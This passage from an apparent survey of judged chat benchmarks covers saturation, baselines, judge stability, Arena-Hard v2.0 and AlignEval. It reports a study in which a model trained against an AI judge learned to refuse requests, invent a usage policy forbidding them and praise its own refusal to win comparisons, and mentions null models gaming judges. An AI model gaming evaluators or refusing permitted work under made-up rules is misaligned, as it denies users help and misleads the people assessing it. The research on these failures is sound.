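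The main advantage of an open judge is that a team can keep a copy that no company can withdraw. A paper can also identify the exact file, as Zhang and Yang did for their three open pairs. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, they had to rely on OpenAI's dated versions. A saved judge may still change some verdicts, because GPU calculations can vary slightly between runs. Using a hosting service, as Lushtaku and colleagues did for most of their tests of judges, gives less protection, but if the service drops an open model, the team can move it to its own machines.

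In early 2024, quality was a strong reason to use closed judges. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* tried Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-70B as MT-Bench judges and found that they often gave no rating. Quality is now a much weaker reason when the goal is to match human preferences, since Gemma-4-31B does as well as the closed models in Lushtaku and colleagues' tests. It is still some reason to use closed judges for detecting factual errors, because closed models that reason before judging have the highest JudgeBench scores.

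Open weights also let someone who wants to cheat test answers against the judge without limit or charge. But keeping the weights secret offers little protection, since a null model, which gives the same answer to every prompt, also scored well with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Saving a judge model preserves its faults as well as its standards, and it will miss more errors as the models it compares improve. A team comparing two recipes can address this by scoring both with a saved open judge, which others can rerun, and again with the strongest judge currently available. If the judges disagree about which recipe is better, the team should report both results.

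## Saturation and the move from MT-Bench to Arena-Hard v2

A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. A team may then learn little from a score, even if it can reproduce that score exactly. Three different faults can cause saturation, and each needs its own fix.

### Three ways a benchmark wears out

MT-Bench's simplest fault is that its grades can't exceed 10. Once GPT-4 gives two models full marks on most questions, only the few remaining questions can separate them. Harder questions leave some room for better models to score higher.

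A win rate can also flatten because the baseline has become too weak. Under the Elo formula, each further 200 points of lead over the baseline adds less to the win rate:

| Lead over the baseline | Win rate | Gain from the last 200 Elo points | Prompts needed to detect the same small Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 1× |
| 200 | 76% | 26 points | 1.4× |
| 400 | 91% | 15 points | 3.0× |
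| 600 | 97% | 6 points | 8.4× |

The last column concerns two recipes separated by a small Elo gap. If both have a win rate near p, the gap between their win rates is proportional to p(1 − p), while the standard error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/n). The number of prompts needed to detect the gap is therefore inversely proportional to p(1 − p). If 500 prompts are enough when both models are level with the baseline, the same Elo gap takes about 4,200 prompts when both lead the baseline by 600 points. A baseline that is too strong has the same effect, because p(1 − p) is as small at a win rate of 3% as at 97%.

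Counting pairs on a single prompt gives the same result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a prompt as helping to rank two models only if the models get different verdicts against the baseline. With twenty models and no ties, 100 of the 190 pairs get different verdicts if ten models beat the baseline on a prompt, but only 19 pairs do if nineteen models beat it.

Arena-Hard's scoring rule pushes scores toward the maximum even faster because it counts a slight win as a full win. Stanford AIMS Lab published plain averages for 72 models on Arena-Hard v0.1, and the highest is o1-mini's 0.79. Rescoring the stored verdicts could therefore recover some of the lost room below the maximum without new judgments.

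The remaining problem occurs when the tested models are more capable than the judge. Scores then stop tracking ability even in the middle of the scale, and harder prompts make this worse. A stronger judge or a set of reference answers fixes the problem.

Qwen3-235B scores nearly the same on Arena-Hard with and without reasoning, and the scores alone don't show why. The cause could be the two-year-old baseline, a judge weaker than the model, or prompts that didn't need the extra reasoning. Judging the same answers against a newer baseline, and then with a stronger judge, would help separate these explanations.

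### What each benchmark repaired

| Benchmark | Weakness it addressed | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 2023 | Vicuna's 80 questions had no follow-ups | 8.96 out of 10 by October 2024 |
| AlpacaEval 1, 2023 | Human graders were slow and expensive | 95.3% for GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 beat the old baseline almost every time | 57.5% by October 2024, length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1, 2024 | MT-Bench separated few strong models | 82.6% by October 2024, 96.1% in 2025 |

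The October 2024 figures are the best verified results that Zheng, Pang and colleagues recorded for comparison with their null models.

AlpacaEval 1 is the clearest case of a weak baseline. It is less clear that MT-Bench was saturated, since its top score of 8.96 is a full point below the maximum of 10. Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard mainly because MT-Bench's confidence intervals overlapped for most pairs of models. High scores leave less room for models to differ, but 80 questions would give wide intervals anywhere on the scale.

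A recent test supports the second explanation. Lushtaku and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 models through several benchmarks, using a 2026 judge that compared each answer with a baseline's. On AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard, scores rose with model size from 0.8B to 27B, and the intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated the sizes less clearly, even with the new judge and baseline comparisons.

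### Arena-Hard v2.0

Arena-Hard v2.0 dates from the spring of 2025. LMArena's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, shows updates to the benchmark's files on 24 April and 1 May of that year. It has 750 prompts in two parts:

| | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 250 |
| Baseline | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and applies style control. The documentation lists GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge. The five possible verdicts are the same as in v0.1.

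The newer baselines again leave the strongest models room to score higher, and o3-mini was a good choice because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it the most informative of 22 candidates. The creative prompts partly offset the technical bias that Li and colleagues acknowledged in v0.1. The hard prompts are still entirely technical, with 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics (Yorke, 2026, *Behind Aggregate Scores*).

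Some descriptions of v2.0 mistakenly attribute its predecessor's results to it. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2*, a page of published scores, lists a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for v2.0. Li and colleagues obtained that figure for v0.1, using different prompts, different models and a different judge.

The figures for v2.0 itself are much lower. With o3-mini as the baseline for all 750 prompts and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' ranking of 22 models had a Kendall correlation of 0.49 with Chatbot Arena's. It therefore reversed roughly a quarter of the pairs (about 59 of 231), whereas v0.1 reversed a tenth of its pairs in Li and colleagues' test. The comparison puts v2.0 at a disadvantage, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not use the official judge and Arena's general ranking covers many kinds of prompt. The newer models may also be closer in strength, and so harder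 to rank. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that the 98.6% applies to v2.0.

### Scores on the new version

The strongest models had little room to improve on v2.0 from the start. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at 86.8% on the hard prompts and 92.4% on the creative ones. Its score on the hard prompts is higher than the best verified score on v0.1 in October 2024. Open models had more room. In June 2026, LLM Stats listed 16 models with an average score of 66.1%, and the highest was MiMo-V2-Flash at 86.2%.

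A score near the top doesn't always come from a strong model. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, using a small reasoning model's judgments as the reward. The model learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbids it, and add an assessment approving of the refusal. On Arena-Hard v2.0's creative prompts, it won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The training judge's prompt had included rules against such tricks. Updating a benchmark's prompts and baselines evidently doesn't make it harder to game.

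In the middle of the scale, the main problem is that models' scores are close together. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the hard prompts three times, at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on an average of 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Scored by Arena-Hard's own method against 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models were within about two points of it. Its score is far from the ceiling, so this is not saturation.

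Yorke's data also suggest a drawback to choosing a well-matched baseline. When one run gave a tie, the outcome changed in 43.4% of comparisons between other runs, compared with about 5% when it gave a clear preference. A baseline close to the tested models makes more prompts informative, but it probably also produces more close calls, which the judge decides less consistently.

Shortening the judge's instructions can change the score more than rerunning the benchmark does. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the score fell by 4.1 points. A team that shortens the instructions to save money should not report its result alongside scores from the standard prompt.

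### A harder benchmark can be worse for small models

Open post-training papers often work with models of a few billion parameters, and for these v2.0 can be too hard. Lushtaku and colleagues ran both versions with Gemma-4-31B as the judge:

| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 81% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 53% | 15% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 51% | 13% |
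| SmolLM3 3B, with reasoning | 24% | 4% |
| Tiny Aya Global 3.35B | 20% | 2% |
| Apertus 8B | 13% | 2% |

Version 2.0 suits Qwen3.5-9B better, because the model's win rate falls from 81% on v0.1 to about 50%. It suits the weakest models less well. On v0.1, the intervals for Tiny Aya (17% to 23%) and Apertus (10% to 15%) don't overlap, but on v2.0 both intervals are 1% to 3%. By the formula above, detecting a small Elo gap takes about 13 times as many prompts at a 2% win rate as at 50%.

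A team comparing recipes on a small base model should use the Arena-Hard version on which its models score closest to 50%, even if that is the older one. If one recipe scores 2% and another 3% on v2.0, the baseline is probably the wrong one for comparing them.

### AlignEval: testing models as judges

A more radical alternative stops judging the tested models' answers altogether. AlignEval, which Liu and colleagues introduced in their 2025 study of benchmarks, gives the tested model the judge's job:

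1. GPT-4o compares 15 models' answers to Arena-Hard prompts with a baseline's answers, in both orders.
2. The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which GPT-4o gave the same verdict in both orders, with one order for each, which leaves 2,671 comparisons.
3. A new model reads each pair and picks the better answer. Its score is its kappa with GPT-4o's verdicts. A second version uses verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

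Once the verdicts exist, testing another model requires no calls to a paid judge, whereas an Arena-Hard run costs $20, according to Liu and colleagues.

The method assumes that models which judge well also answer well. To check this, Liu and colleagues ranked the 15 models in both roles, using GPT-4o as the reference both times. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval's. Without the filter in step 2, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. They were also generally much lower when weaker models replaced GPT-4o. AlignEval's rankings agree with Chatbot Arena's about as well as Arena-Hard's do.

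That evidence comes from models of different families and sizes, so it may not apply to two recipes on the same base model. DPO can change how a model writes without changing which answers it recognises as good, and AlignEval would then miss any improvement. Conversely, Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its AlignEval rank without making its answers better.

AlignEval is also biased towards related models. The GPT-4o version ranks an earlier GPT-4o second of 23 models, and the Claude version ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Liu and colleagues recommend averaging a model's AlignEval rank with its rank on IFEval, which uses a program to score responses.

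### What recent papers report

Judged chat scores remain common in papers on training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a variant of DPO, reports Arena-Hard win rates and the share of each of the five verdicts. The shares are useful because they show whether a model wins narrowly or clearly.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses a wider set of benchmarks for tasks without checkable answers. It adds EQ-Bench's creative writing test to AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In that test, Claude Sonnet scores answers to 32 prompts against a rubric (a list of criteria) and compares them in pairs, so the judge is still a language model. The paper also uses NoveltyBench, whose 1,100 prompts call for varied answers. For that benchmark, it relies mainly on a classifier trained on human labels, because a reward model would be easier to exploit.

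In reports on whole models, judged chat can be a small part of the evidence. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, describe Audex, a model from NVIDIA that adds audio to the text model Nemotron-Cascade 2. Their main table has 17 text benchmarks, and Arena-Hard v2 is the only one that scores open-ended chat by preference. It appears under "Alignment" beside IFBench, a newer test of the same kind as IFEval. The last column below comes from the knowledge section:

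| Model | Arena-Hard v2 | IFBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 |
| Audex | 81.6 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 65.4 | 70.2 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 56.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B Thinking | 55.1 | 52.4 | 80.4 |
| Step-Audio R1.1 | 44.3 | 32.2 | 75.3 |

Arena-Hard v2 and IFBench rank the six models in the same order, while MMLU-Pro puts Qwen3.5 first and Nemotron-Cascade 2 fourth. For a coarse ranking of models this different, IFBench, the checkable test, could have replaced Arena-Hard v2, the judged one. The comparison between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Audex is the closest to a test of recipes. Audex, which adds audio, scores 1.9 points lower on Arena-Hard v2 and 5.1 points lower on IFBench, so the judged score alone would have made the loss from adding audio look smaller.

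### Why keep judged chat tests

Tests that a program can check also saturate. In Liu and colleagues' table, five of the 23 models score between 89.3 and 92.2 on IFEval, so it has little room left for strong models. These tests also cover only what a program can verify, such as whether every sentence of a travel post starts with the letter A, and not whether the post is worth reading.

Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that the two kinds of test complement each other. Averaging the Arena-Hard and IFEval rankings gave a correlation of 0.946 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, higher than either reached alone, though with only 23 models the gain could be chance. Averaging IFEval's ranking with the one from AlpacaEval's raw win rate gave only 0.891, lower than IFEval alone, so a judged test is worth adding only if it is reasonably good by itself.

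Judged comparisons and checks of explicit instructions also fail in different ways. A model that refuses every request and praises its own refusal can win a judged comparison, even though it would fail most of the checks. The checks would pass a model that stays within every word limit but writes nothing useful, which would lose the comparison.

Live human voting avoids an ageing baseline because voters compare new models with current ones, and ratings have no upper limit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that the site was still adding models to its text leaderboard in October 2026. That month it also introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports of completed work. Single-answer chat benchmarks cannot detect these failures, even with new prompts and baselines.
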